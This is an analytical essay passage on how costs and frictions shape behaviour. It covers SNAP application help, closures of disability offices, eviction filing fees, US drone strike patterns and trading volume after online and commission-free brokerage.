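where ε is negative if she underestimates it. If people judge correctly, an ordeal can't do much damage to those it keeps out: anyone who gives up rather than spend $80 worth of time must have had less than $80 to gain. But with ε at −0.6, a benefit of $150 looks like $60. The low earner with the ten-hour form then gives up too, and loses $70 by doing so. Much of the disagreement about ordeals comes down to how common such mistakes are, and whether needy people make more of them.

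Finkelstein and Notowidigdo tested this on about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania. All had Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, so they probably qualified for SNAP, but they weren't receiving it. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. The first received a letter telling them that they probably qualified and whom to call, then a reminder postcard if they did not respond. The second received almost the same letter, but with the number of a charity whose staff filled in the application over the phone and helped collect the documents. The third received nothing.

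| After nine months | No contact | Letter | Letter and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 8% | 15% | 24% |
| Enrolled | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Average monthly benefit of those enrolled | $146 | $115 | $101 |
| Share of those enrolled on the $16 minimum | 19% | 31% | 37% |

About 90% of the increase remained after 23 months, so it did not come only from people doing sooner what they would have done anyway, which was a concern with the gallbladder operations.

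SNAP pays less to people with higher net incomes, so the falling averages mean that the extra enrollees were better off. If the people who would have enrolled without help still received $146 a month, those who enrolled because of the help received only about $80. They had also been less ill. To that extent, the ordinary application process had kept out people with less need, as Nichols and Zeckhauser expected.

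But about 70% of the people who received a letter never called, and they looked needier than those who did. Making the call easier doesn't help someone who never opens the letter. The friction seems to have kept out some people with little at stake and some with a lot at stake, and the trial mainly reached those with little at stake. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also estimate that needier people underestimated the benefit by more, so help that reached needier people would have done more good than the trial did.

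The added enrollees were still entitled to the money. The office turned down about a quarter of applications in all three groups, so the help didn't draw in a disproportionate number of ineligible applicants. The trial was a success if the goal is to pay everyone who qualifies, but less of one if the goal is to get each dollar to the poorest.

Deshpande and Li studied the reverse change, in which applying became harder. The Social Security Administration closed 118 local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits but had no part in the medical decision. The researchers compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. Applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. If the closures had mainly discouraged weak claims, awards would have fallen by less than applications.

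In a typical postal area, the closures prevented 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards each quarter. Nearly four in five of the people deterred from applying would therefore have qualified, compared with about half of applicants before the closures. The declines were largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

The added inconvenience looks small. The drive to the nearest open office grew by about ten minutes, the wait there by five minutes, and the time to process a claim by three or four days. Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the fall in applications to the longer drive and 54% to crowding at the remaining offices. They calculate that the people who gave up behaved as though their time were worth $100 an hour. Few of them can have earned close to that, so either the closures caused trouble that the figures don't measure or many people made a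 bad decision.

Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved. This estimate assumes the government's own standard of who is disabled enough to deserve benefits. If only the most severely disabled deserve them, the closures were a net gain, because most of the people they discouraged had less severe conditions.

Deshpande and Li contrast their result with a trial in Indonesia, where requiring people to apply in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, kept out mainly richer households. Applying in person takes time, while a disability claim requires medical records and long forms, so the difference is consistent with time screening out the rich and paperwork screening out the less educated. But the programmes differ in many other ways, and a handful of studies can't establish the pattern.

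### Court fees and eviction

People who give up on a benefit claim are the ones who lose out. But when a landlord files for eviction, the tenant may suffer even if she keeps her home, because the filing leaves a record that makes it harder to rent another one.

American landlords pay a court fee to file an eviction case. Gomory, Massey and colleagues (2023) found in *When it's cheap to file an eviction case, tenants pay the price* that the fee ranged from $15 in much of Maryland to $350 in one Alabama county. They estimate that a fee $100 higher reduces filings by 2.25 a year per 100 renting households. The median neighbourhood in their data had only 3.3 filings per 100. Judgments against tenants fall by 0.64 per 100 households, so most of the filings that a higher fee prevents would not have led to a judgment. Gomory and colleagues say that where fees are low, many landlords use the court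 to collect late rent, sometimes filing repeatedly against a tenant who always catches up. The effect of fees was much larger in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where landlords file more often.

These estimates come from comparing places that differ in more than their fees. Georgia, for example, charges more than Mississippi but has a higher filing rate. The researchers adjusted for income, rents and other differences, and they point out that many fees are accidents of local history and may have been raised for reasons such as funding a court library. That makes the comparison more credible, but a state that keeps its fees low may also favour landlords in ways that are harder to measure. The straight-line estimate also can't hold everywhere, because it implies that raising the fee by $150 would remove 3.4 filings per 100 households, which is more than the median neighbourhood has.

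Maryland has since provided a rough test. The Baltimore Banner's *For some Maryland landlords, filing for eviction is a monthly routine* describes how the old system worked. Landlords could add the filing fee to the tenant's bill, so filing cost them almost nothing. They filed 671,000 cases in 2019, in a state with just over 800,000 renting households. One tenant paid his rent on the 19th of each month, when his Social Security money came, and his management company filed against him in 31 of 36 months. He always paid by the court date, along with about $70 in filing and late fees. In his county, one filing agency handled a quarter of the electronic cases, and only 3.3% of cases ended in eviction.

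On 1 October 2024, the fee for filing a case over unpaid rent rose from $15 to $50, or to $60 in Baltimore City, according to the District Court of Maryland's *Filing Fees Increase for Civil Cases* (2024). The Baltimore Banner (2025) reports that landlords may no longer pass the fee on to tenants. The District Court of Maryland counted 394,702 filings over unpaid rent in the year to June 2024. Maryland Courts recorded 368,263 the following year, a fall of 7%, with the new fee in force for nine months of it. Evictions fell by 10%, from 21,284 to 19,243.

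A drop of 26,000 filings is about four times what Gomory and colleagues' estimate would imply for a $35 increase. But landlords in Maryland file so often that the drop barely changed their habits, even though the fee had more than tripled. It is also unclear how much of the drop the fee caused. Filings fell by 11% in Baltimore County but rose by 4% in Montgomery County, though the fee had gone up by the same amount in both. Evictions also fell by more than filings, when they should have fallen by less if the fee had mainly stopped routine filings against tenants who were going to pay. Something else was probably reducing evictions at the same time.

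Adam Skolnik, who runs a Maryland landlords' association, told The Baltimore Banner that owners would raise rents to cover a higher fee, and that its supporters wanted "to fine property owners for accessing the justice system". The state expected the increase to bring in $13.3 million a year, or about $16 per renting household if landlords recovered all of it through rents. Skolnik's objection about access is stronger. A landlord whose tenant won't pay has a right to go to court, just as the widow has a right to apply for help with her rent, and friction makes both harder.

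### When the same friction is waste and when it protects

Whether friction is waste or protection depends on whether the action it stops would have harmed someone else. Suppose a $50 fee stops one person from correcting an error in her own records, which would have been worth $40 to her. It also stops a landlord from filing a case worth $40 to him that would have cost his tenant $200. Stopping the correction loses $40 and protects nobody, while stopping the case avoids a net loss of $160. The fee and the benefit to the person acting are the same in both cases, so anyone who considers only that person will miss the difference.

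Friction can still be useful for a decision that affects only the person making it if people tend to decide rashly, as with a waiting period before a large bank transfer. Otherwise, the usual defence of friction is that it saves money for someone else, such as the taxpayers who fund a benefit. That is a good reason for a legislature to decide carefully who should qualify, but a poor reason to make claiming difficult for people who already qualify. Schmitz and colleagues have the same misgiving about fees as a defence against AI-written requests.

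When an act harms others, friction still stops the acts that matter least to the actor, which may not be the most harmful ones. It protects people well when actors with weak motives usually also have weak justifications. Police who would follow a suspect for $240 but not for $184,800 probably have little evidence against him. A landlord deterred by a $50 fee probably expected to get his rent anyway. The disability programme did not fit this pattern, because most of the people who gave up had good claims.

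Many fees don't reflect this distinction. In Minnesota, Gomory and colleagues report, filing for eviction, divorce or adoption costs the same. Maryland's new law, however, adds $35 to the fee for evicting a tenant over unpaid rent and only $10 to the fee for other civil cases. A landlord who is owed several months' rent will hardly notice the extra $35, but one who files against the same tenants every month, and can no longer pass the fee on to them, has a reason to wait until the 19th.

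## Drone strikes: added force or a replacement for other force?

Danger to soldiers is a much greater deterrent than court fees or crowded offices, and it can keep a government from using force at all. Armed drones remove that danger for the side that flies them. If weaker deterrents lead to more action, drones should lead to more attacks. But a government may also use a drone in place of a bomber or commandos, which adds no attacks.

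### The moral hazard argument and the reply to it

John Kaag and Sarah Kreps made the best-known case that drones add force. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, set out their argument and test part of it. Kaag and Kreps argue that risk used to hold governments back. A state that wanted to kill somebody abroad had to risk its own soldiers or agents. It also risked public anger if they died or were captured, and retaliation if they succeeded. Drones remove most of these risks, so that such killings now, in their words, "cost so very little to use".

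Drone strikes endanger the people who live near the target but not the attacking government's own forces. On this argument, the government will therefore approve strikes for weaker reasons or with poorer prospects of success, and voters will let it because they lose nobody. Kaag and Kreps add that a military that can strike with impunity comes to believe too easily that its strikes work. Walsh and Schulzke argue that these effects should be strongest in wars of choice. A country under invasion will fight with whatever weapons it has, but when a government could instead negotiate or do nothing, the lower risk may lead it to choose force.

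The counterargument is that a government at war with al-Qaeda would have attacked its members even without drones, using raids, missiles or piloted aircraft. In an article republished by Transcend, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that compiled a record of American drone strikes, says drones suited Barack Obama's aim of fighting al-Qaeda while getting out of ground wars. The Bureau counts 563 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under Obama and 57 under George W. Bush.

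Using drones instead of fighting a ground war could save many lives. Walsh and Schulzke compare the 800 or so civilian deaths that critics attribute to drones in those three countries with the American military's estimate that 66,000 civilians died in Iraq between 2004 and 2009. But the Iraqi figure isn't limited to people killed by American troops, and an invasion of Pakistan or Yemen was never a likely alternative to drones.

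Afghanistan is a better example of replacement. Obama withdrew most American troops at the end of 2014, and air attacks then increased. According to the Bureau's article, American forces dropped 1,337 weapons there in 2016, 40% more than in 2015. Someone who counted only bombs would conclude that the United States was using more force, although far fewer of its soldiers were fighting.

### American strikes by year and country

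According to *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021), the first known strike by an armed drone killed an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen in 2002. Strikes in Pakistan began in 2004 and remained occasional until the second half of 2008. *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025), published by the Washington think tank New America, lists 48 U.S. strikes in Pakistan under Bush, 353 under Obama, 13 in Donald Trump's first year and none since the middle of 2018. Peter Bergen of New America told the Senate in 2013 that the average interval between strikes had shrunk under Obama from 40 days to four by mid-2011.

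Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* breaks down the think tank's figures by year and country. Drones carried out about 95% of these strikes, and piloted aircraft or missiles accounted for most of the rest.

| Year | Pakistan | Yemen | Somalia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 54 | 2 | 1 | 57 |
| 2010 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 101 |
| 2011 | 72 | 12 | 4 | 88 |
| 2012 | 48 | 56 | 2 | 106 |
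| 2013 | 26 | 25 | 2 | 53 |
| 2014 | 22 | 17 | 3 | 42 |
| 2015 | 10 | 24 | 5 | 39 |
| 2016, to 9 June | 3 | 16 | 9 | 28 |

The figure for Pakistan in 2010 is probably too low. The Express Tribune's *At least 1,623 militants killed in US drone strikes* gives New America's count for that year as 122, which fits the total of 353 much better. 2010 was the peak year with either figure.

The technology explains little of this rise and fall. The United States had armed drones for six years before using them heavily in Pakistan. It then used them less and less there, although they had become no more dangerous for their crews. The low risk to crews seems to have made frequent strikes possible without causing them.

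Strikes in Pakistan fell partly because they moved to other countries. Between 2010 and 2012, strikes in Pakistan fell by more than half while strikes in Yemen rose from 1 to 56, and the combined total was higher in 2012 than in 2011. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *CIA drone strikes in Pakistan fall to lowest level in 8 years* (2016) suggests the military may have needed its drones more in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. If so, the number of drones limited the number of strikes, and a strike in one country could replace a strike in another. But the move to Yemen can't explain why the combined total fell from 106 to 42 in two years.

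### Who has to approve a strike

In Somalia, the number of strikes has recently jumped without a comparable change in the aircraft. The Long War Journal (2026) counts 48 American strikes there during Joe Biden's four years as president, and at least 207 between Trump's return to office in January 2025 and July 2026. The rate rose from one a month to almost twelve. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 124, nearly double the previous record of 63, set in 2019. These counts include any strikes by piloted aircraft.

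Biden also had drones, but he controlled their use more tightly than Trump does. Weiss (2026), in *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab*, reports that the Trump administration lets local commanders authorise strikes, whereas Obama and Biden had centralised the decision. A commander who doesn't have to persuade Washington saves time and effort, and may risk less blame if the strike follows the rules. A president can therefore make strikes easier to carry out by loosening the approval process, without buying new aircraft.

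Something similar happened in Trump's first term. In March 2017 he declared Somalia and parts of Yemen areas of active hostilities, which removed the need for White House approval of strikes there (Alfano, Clarr and colleagues, *Strategic Drones*, 2025). Strikes in Somalia reached a record 63 in 2019. New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* notes that the campaigns in both countries were already growing in Obama's last years, though less sharply.

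The benefit the government saw in striking may also have changed. American forces concentrated in 2025 on the Somali branch of Islamic State and then turned back to al-Shabaab, the country's al-Qaeda affiliate. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Escalation of U.S. Airstrikes in Somalia* attributes the increase partly to the threat that officials believed such groups posed to the United States itself. A president who loosens the rules probably also wants more strikes, so the effect of looser rules is hard to separate from the effect of wanting more strikes.

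Tightening the rules had a less clear effect on the number of strikes than on civilian deaths. In May 2013 Obama announced that strikes outside declared war zones would require "near certainty" that no civilian would be harmed. Officials told Raman and colleagues that they had begun applying the standard about two years earlier, so the researchers compared strikes in Pakistan before and after July 2011. Civilian deaths averaged 11.9 a month before then and 1.7 afterward. The researchers estimate that the new standard prevented about 12 a month.

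Strikes also fell, from an average of 5.2 a month to 3.2, but they did not drop suddenly in July 2011 as deaths did. The stricter standard seems to have changed how officials chose and carried out strikes more than how many they approved. In the threshold model, a more demanding approval process should discourage some strikes at once. That may not have happened because officials had enough targets that met the new standard, or because crews waited for bystanders to leave.

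The evidence for the fall in deaths is weaker than the averages make it appear. When Raman and colleagues use a longer period on each side of July 2011, their estimate of the fall shrinks from about 12 deaths a month to between 8 and 10. On their most cautious test, chance could explain either result. They also chose July 2011 partly because the figures changed direction around then, which makes it easier to find a sharp drop at that date.

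### Strikes before elections

Alfano and colleagues examined whether the timing of 989 drone strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen between 2009 and 2020 had a political motive. Under Obama, at least one strike took place in 76% of weeks. In the five weeks before a presidential or midterm election, the chance of a strike was 35 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the time of year, recent terrorist attacks and the economy. They found no such increase under Trump, who had passed much of his authority to the military.

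An election raises the political benefit of a drone strike, since most polls show that American voters approve of drone strikes, but it doesn't make the strike cheaper. The benefit is small and lasts a few weeks, so it could hardly justify sending troops, but it might change the decision on a strike that puts no American in danger. Piloted airstrikes, which are less popular and endanger a crew, did not become more common before elections.

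After the vote, drone strikes returned to their normal frequency. They should have become unusually rare if Obama had only brought strikes forward, which suggests that some of the earlier strikes were extra. Drones also did not appear to replace piloted aircraft, whose strikes barely changed in the same weeks, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall.

The finding is based on four elections, or about 20 weeks. Alfano and colleagues count weeks with a strike rather than individual strikes, so five strikes in five different weeks count as more activity than five in one week. If 76% of weeks normally have a strike, the share can't rise by more than 24 points, so an estimate of 35 points must come partly from the adjustments. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

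### Killing and capture

Kreps and Lushenko reported on Good Authority in 2021 that US forces carried out 200 drone strikes between 2011 and 2013 but tried to capture high-profile suspects only three times, although the United States said it preferred to capture terrorists. Bergen testified that the lowest estimate of deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan under Obama, 1,614, was about double the number of people Bush had sent to the prison at Guantanamo Bay.

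These figures show that killing was far more common than capture, but we can't tell from them how many strikes replaced a raid. Obama's rules allowed a strike only if capture was infeasible. Read literally, that means no approved strike took the place of a capture. But in practice, feasibility depends on how much danger commanders will accept for their troops, and they have little reason to accept any when they can use an armed drone instead.

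Without drones, some of the 200 strikes might have been raids in which the suspect could surrender, and others might never have happened. Even a strike that only replaces a raid can be much worse for the suspect. Kreps, who helped make the moral hazard argument famous, writes with Lushenko that nobody can prove that drones lower the threshold for conflict, and that the evidence for it is circumstantial and anecdotal.

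### What officers and voters say they would do

Records of strikes leave out the attacks that leaders considered and rejected. Experiments can include these decisions, but only by asking about hypothetical attacks. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) described a crisis to 78 military officers at two US Air Force colleges. In the scenario, a hostile state that had threatened its neighbours was developing chemical weapons, and the United States planned to destroy the factory. Each officer was told which force would carry out the attack, that it had a moderate chance of success, and that there was a 50% chance the enemy would attack that force. Lin-Greenberg put nearly the same question to 303 members of the public.

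| Force in the plan | Officers who would launch | Members of the public who would launch |
|---|---|---|
| Special operations troops | 8% (2 of 25) | 61% (62 of 102) |
| Piloted bomber | 31% (8 of 26) | 52% (50 of 96) |
| Drone | 63% (17 of 27) | 57% (60 of 105) |

The officers' answers give a rough estimate of how much force drones add. Suppose everyone willing to send a bomber would also send a drone. Out of 100 proposed attacks, officers who had only a bomber would approve 31, and officers who had a drone would approve 63. The drone would replace 31 bomber attacks and add 32 strikes, so about half the drone strikes would be extra. If ground troops were the only alternative, 55 of the 63 would be extra. The groups of officers are so small that the true shares could be very different.

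Real planners also have more than one alternative. One Air Force major who rejected the bomber suggested a drone or a cruise missile instead. Lin-Greenberg counted that answer as a decision not to launch, although the major was willing to attack. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much force a drone adds for a country that already has cruise missiles.

Among the public, the differences between the three forces were no larger than chance could produce. Many people said the attack would make the United States or its allies safer, whichever force carried it out. Lin-Greenberg suspected that ordinary people found it odd to be asked to launch an attack, and asked another 1,609 whether they approved of the government's plan. Their approval did depend on which force would carry out the attack.

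| Force in the plan | Approve when success is unlikely | Approve when success is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 16% | 53% |
| Piloted aircraft | 20% | 61% |
| Drone | 40% | 77% |

The chance of success affected approval more than the choice of force did. More people approved of sending troops on a mission that would probably succeed than of sending a drone on one that would probably fail. But for both kinds of mission, approval was about 24 percentage points higher for drones than for ground troops, which more than doubled approval for the mission that would probably fail. This gives some support to Kaag and Kreps's fear that drones make people more willing to support attacks that are unlikely to succeed.

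Walsh and Schulzke tested whether drones make people stop caring whether an attack is necessary. They wrote a news story about an American plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge from militants. Different versions had drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops carry out the attack. In half of them, the defence secretary thought that alternatives, such as flying in more Iraqi soldiers, were likely to work, and in the other half that they were not. If drones create this moral hazard, Walsh and Schulzke reasoned, good alternatives should reduce support for an attack by ground troops but make little difference to support for a drone strike.

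Good alternatives made people 10 to 20% less likely to support the attack, regardless of the weapon. The results for about 1,150 readers imply that good alternatives cut the odds of a more favourable answer by 49% for drones, 37% for piloted aircraft and 55% for ground troops. The differences between weapons could easily be due to chance, and they don't fit the moral hazard argument, under which the reduction for piloted aircraft should fall between the other two.

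Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones do not create a moral hazard among the American public, but their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that people still prefer a peaceful alternative that is likely to work, even when drones are available. In other chapters of their book, people were more willing on average to support attacks by drones than by ground troops. Drones can raise support for every attack by a similar amount while leaving people just as sensitive to the alternatives. Some attacks that would have been slightly too unpopular then become acceptable, which is enough for the threshold model to hold.

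Drones keep pilots out of danger, but they may also increase the blame a president faces when civilians die. Walsh and Schulzke found that people who had been led to expect few civilian casualties felt more regret and more sympathy for the victims than others did after the same number of deaths. That blame would restrain strikes only where the public hears about the deaths.

### More force but less escalation

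Lin-Greenberg takes a third position, that drones make governments readier to send forces into a crisis but that the resulting confrontations are less likely to escalate. In 2017, for example, Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone deep inside Pakistani territory, one of several that had crossed the border that year. Iran had long owned hundreds of piloted aircraft that could have made such flights but had rarely sent them, so the drone flights seem to have been additional rather than replacements for piloted ones. The shootdown did not lead to serious conflict.

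Two incidents in 2015 suggest why. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed across its border, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a piloted Russian jet. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria and imposed economic sanctions on Turkey. The death of the jet's pilot may explain the stronger response, but a jet is also a more valuable weapon, and Russia may have felt more need to respond after a second incident in two months.

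To hold such differences constant, Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them 30 minutes to respond to an imaginary country that had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and three read that it was a piloted MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

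None of the four teams that lost a drone chose military strikes. They proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. One team's consensus was "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew chose strikes. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew.

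Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 officers about a similar attack. They favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a piloted aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. The absence of deaths therefore does not fully explain the milder response to drone losses.

An earlier exercise with the same seven teams is better evidence of replacement. The teams had to photograph a suspected training camp near a hostile border, using a drone, a piloted aircraft or both. Six teams sent only the drone, and the seventh sent both. The exercise shows how readily military planners will swap one aircraft for the other when both do the job equally well, but it can't show whether drones add missions, because every team had to fly something.

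Other researchers are less confident that drones calm a crisis. Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose 2016 article Lin-Greenberg discusses, thought unclear rules for responding to drones could cause misunderstandings and further escalation, though the loss of a drone need not do so. More flights also mean more chances to lose an aircraft. Suppose a country makes 10 piloted flights a year near a rival's border, loses one aircraft in every 50 flights and always retaliates. On average, it will retaliate once every five years. If it switches to drones, makes 40 flights a year with the same loss rate and retaliates after only a quarter of its losses, it will still retaliate once every five years.

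That example assumes that the rival shoots down drones no more often than piloted aircraft. Members of four of Lin-Greenberg's seven teams expected a rival to be more willing to fire on a drone, and he reports a similar finding from another wargame. If the rival shot down drones twice as often, the country in the example would retaliate twice as often as before. Whether more force with less escalation is an improvement depends on these rates, which nobody has measured outside a wargame.

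The argument also concerns crises between states, in which each side can shoot down the other's aircraft and both have reason to fear a war. It fits US attacks on militants in Somalia or Yemen less well. The militants have few ways to strike back at US forces, so restraint after a lost drone does little to make up for any extra strikes. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, whom Walsh and Schulzke quote, expects such groups to attack civilians instead, because soldiers are out of reach.

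### Cheaper drones and longer lists of targets

Drones can save money as well as lives. Lin-Greenberg puts the price of a Predator at just over $4 million, compared with $17 million for a piloted MC-12 with similar abilities. One-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit the target, can cost much less than a Predator. Russia and Ukraine fire them at each other, and the United States first used them in combat in February 2026.

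The moral hazard argument applies less directly to one-way drones. A cruise missile already carries no crew, so replacing it with a one-way drone saves money but doesn't further reduce the danger to the attacker's forces. The cheaper drones would lead to more attacks if a shortage of expensive missiles had been holding a government back, as a shortage of larger drones may have done in Pakistan. If the government fires them at targets it would otherwise have shelled or bombed, even many launches may add little force.

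Drones make it less dangerous to attack a target that somebody has already found. Software that identifies possible targets, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza, reduces the work of finding them. It therefore increases the number of occasions for attack, even if each attack is no easier to carry out than before. It could also replace analysts who would have found the same targets more slowly.

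Preparing a target has been a substantial part of the work of a drone strike. Alfano and colleagues describe the procedure set out in leaked American military documents. Intelligence staff built a file on a suspect and passed it up the chain of command to the president. Once he approved, forces had 60 days to carry out the strike. In Afghanistan, half of the strikes took place within 11 days. If the 60 days ran out, the analysts had to begin again. Raman and colleagues add that planners estimated the likely harm to bystanders and a lawyer reviewed the case.

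If software speeds up only the first of these steps, files will pile up for the people who do the rest. A longer list of targets then leads to more attacks only if the military hires more reviewers, spends less time on each file or drops some of the checks. The length of the list is therefore a poor measure of added force. It would be more useful to know how many listed targets the military attacked and how long reviewers spent on each before approving it.

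### How to tell added strikes from replacements

The best evidence would be the military's files on proposed attacks, including rejected ones. They could show whether a drone strike added force, because planners had earlier rejected a raid on the same person as too dangerous, or replaced other force, because they had already approved a bomber. Governments keep most of these files secret, and the people who write them may not record options that everyone involved already knows are hopeless.

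Bad weather offers another way to test whether drone strikes replace raids. Alfano and colleagues show that unusually heavy cloud prevents drone strikes, and cloud is unrelated to how much a president wants to attack. If raids became more frequent in cloudy weeks, that would suggest that drones replace raids when the sky is clear. If the number of raids stayed the same and the people on the target list survived, the strikes in clear weeks would be added force. Researchers would have to follow each case for at least the 60 days that an approval lasted, because a strike that cloud prevents this week may take place next month. They would also have to account for cloud's effect on the helicopters and surveillance that raids depend on.

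Alfano and colleagues have already made this comparison between countries. For most of the year, cloud over three of the four countries made no difference to strikes in the fourth, but in the five weeks before an election it made them more likely. Officials normally seem to have treated each target separately, but before an election they apparently wanted a strike and cared less about where it happened.

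To test whether drone strikes add to other force or replace it, a study would need weekly figures for drone strikes, raids, captures, missile attacks and piloted airstrikes in every country to which the drones could move. Data from Pakistan alone would make the fall in strikes after 2010 look like restraint, because they would leave out the increase in Yemen. According to the Long War Journal, US Africa Command no longer publishes complete information on its strikes in Somalia, and sometimes leaves out where they took place and whether anyone died.

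## Trading: how strongly the number of trades follows the cost

Stock markets record every trade and its price, and brokers publish what they charge, whereas governments keep their rejected strikes secret. Kelleher (2019) reports that an American selling a few shares around 1970 would probably have paid a few hundred dollars in commission. After regulators abolished fixed commissions in 1975, the discount broker Charles Schwab charged $70. Online brokers charged about $15 in the 1990s and later about $5, and in October 2019 several large brokers stopped charging commissions.

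Besides commission, an investor pays the spread, the gap between the price at which she can buy a share and the lower price at which she can sell it. Trading also used to take effort. According to *The Internet and the Investor* (Barber and Odean, 2001), a single trade through a traditional broker took several telephone calls. The paper's figures imply that in 2000 the broker Merrill Lynch handled about six trades a day for each of its investment professionals, while the online broker E*Trade handled about 100 a day per employee.

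### Retirement savers who could trade online

In *How does the Internet affect trading?*, Choi, Laibson and Metrick (2001) studied savers in the retirement plans of two large American companies, which the researchers call Alpha and Omega. The savers could move their savings between funds by telephone and, from August 1998, also online. They paid nothing to trade, so the website could save them only time and effort.

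Within 18 months, the trading rate at Alpha had quadrupled. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because share prices had become more volatile and people in general were trading more. The researchers therefore adjusted for market conditions, existing trends and activity in the plans of 17 companies that had no website. They estimate that the website increased the number of trades by 112% at Alpha and 81% at Omega. Trading was still rare. On an average day before the website, about one Alpha saver in 370 traded, and the estimated effect would raise that to about one in 175.

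Trading increased gradually, with no clear jump when the websites opened. Choi and colleagues compare the change to a supermarket opening a mile from people who used to drive twenty miles to shop. These people shop more often and buy less each time, but they take a while to change their habits. If savers adjusted in the same way, the growth in trading would have slowed once most of them had moved online.

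A gradual rise is harder to attribute to the website than a sudden one, because anything else that was growing at the two companies would show a similar pattern. The companies also chose when to open their websites. They told the researchers that they wanted to communicate better with savers and give them easier access to their accounts, which makes it less likely that they were responding to demand for more trading.

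Processing the trades still cost money, but in these plans all the members or the employer paid for it, so a saver who traded every week paid no more than one who never traded. This is the same kind of moral hazard as in health insurance, on a smaller scale.

### Old trades in smaller pieces

The number of trades can double without anyone moving more money. A saver who used to switch $10,000 in one telephone call may now switch $5,000 on each of two evenings. Large investors split their orders deliberately, because a single huge order would move the price against them.

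Turnover, the share of all savings that people move in a given period, avoids this problem because two trades of $5,000 count the same as one of $10,000. Choi and colleagues estimate that the website raised turnover by 45% at Alpha and 64% at Omega, although the Alpha estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The average increase in turnover is about 55%, compared with about 97% for the number of trades.

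If the new trades had been as large as the old ones, 55 extra trades for every 100 old ones would have produced the whole rise in turnover. There were 97, so splitting can account for at most about 42 of them. Some of those 42 probably weren't splitting, because people who traded online had smaller accounts. But habits did change. Before the website, Alpha savers who later used it moved about as large a share of their savings per trade as those who never did. Afterwards, the average online sale at Alpha involved 55% of the saver's portfolio, compared with 71% for the average telephone sale. Splitting therefore accounts for a good part of the extra trades, but not most of them.

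### From the telephone to the screen

*Online Investors* (Barber and Odean, 2002) followed 1,607 investors who switched from telephone to online trading in the 1990s. They paid for each trade, which makes it possible to estimate an elasticity. *Is Online Trading Dangerous to Your Wealth?* (Corrigan, 1999) gives the figures from an early version of the research. Before switching, the investors turned over 70% of their portfolios a year. Their annualized turnover rose to 120% in the first month online and then settled at 96%.

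Buying a share and later selling it had cost them 4.40% of the amount invested, made up of 3.27% in commissions and 1.13% in spread. Online it cost 3.37%. For changes this large, the usual way to calculate an elasticity is to divide the logarithm of one ratio by the logarithm of the other:

ln(96 / 70) / ln(4.40 / 3.37) = 0.316 / 0.267 ≈ 1.2.

That makes demand just elastic, but the result depends on whether small trades are included. A companion article, *Does Online Trading Change Investor Behavior?* (2002), also gives costs that include trades of less than $1,000, for which commissions take a larger share. With those trades included, the total cost fell from 6.3% to 4.3%, and the elasticity drops to about 0.8.

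Both figures are probably too high, because they are calculated as if commissions and spreads explained all the extra trading. Trading online also saved time. A more serious problem is that the investors chose to switch, and some may have done so because they already planned to trade more. Barber and Odean acknowledged in 2001 that neither their research nor the retirement study could prove that the internet caused the increase.

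Responses also varied widely around the average. According to the companion article, the median household's turnover barely rose, while a tenth of households increased theirs by 109% or more. Most of these investors evidently had few trades they were putting off because of the cost.

The extra trading did not make the investors richer. After costs, they beat the market by 2.4% a year before the switch and lagged it by 3.5% afterwards. Part of that reversal was probably good luck running out, because their earlier success came from shares they already held rather than from their trading. It is fairer to compare their returns with what they would have earned by leaving their portfolios alone, and Corrigan reports that on this measure active online trading cost them about 4% a year. Although each trade became cheaper after the switch, total trading costs rose from about 1.8 to 2.3 percentage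 points of annual return.

The simple threshold model cannot explain this result, because it assumes that people act only when they gain by it. Barber and Odean conclude that overconfidence can explain the pattern and that lower costs do not. Their investors had recently done well, and they now had far more data and could place every order themselves, which may have made them feel in control. Like the older Americans who underestimated the benefit of applying for food assistance, these investors misjudged the benefit of acting, but they overestimated it. Going online may therefore have both lowered the cost of a trade and made it seem more valuable.

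Choi and colleagues found no evidence that the added online trading by savers at Alpha and Omega was successful, and no significant difference in performance between online and telephone trades.

### Free trades

Commissions ended in 2019, and InvestmentNews' *Free stock trades lure mom-and-pop investors* reported that daily trades at TD Ameritrade and E*Trade had almost doubled since that September, to a record. But share prices were also rising strongly, which attracts small investors whatever the commission. Without a comparison group of similar customers who kept paying commissions, we can't tell how much of the increase came from free trades.

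A flat fee takes a larger share of a small trade than of a large one. A $4.95 fee is about 0.05% of a $10,000 purchase but about 5% of a $100 purchase, and the investor pays again when she sells. Abolishing the fee therefore most helps people with little to invest and anyone who wants to spread one purchase over many days. The number of trades would rise much faster than the amount of money traded.

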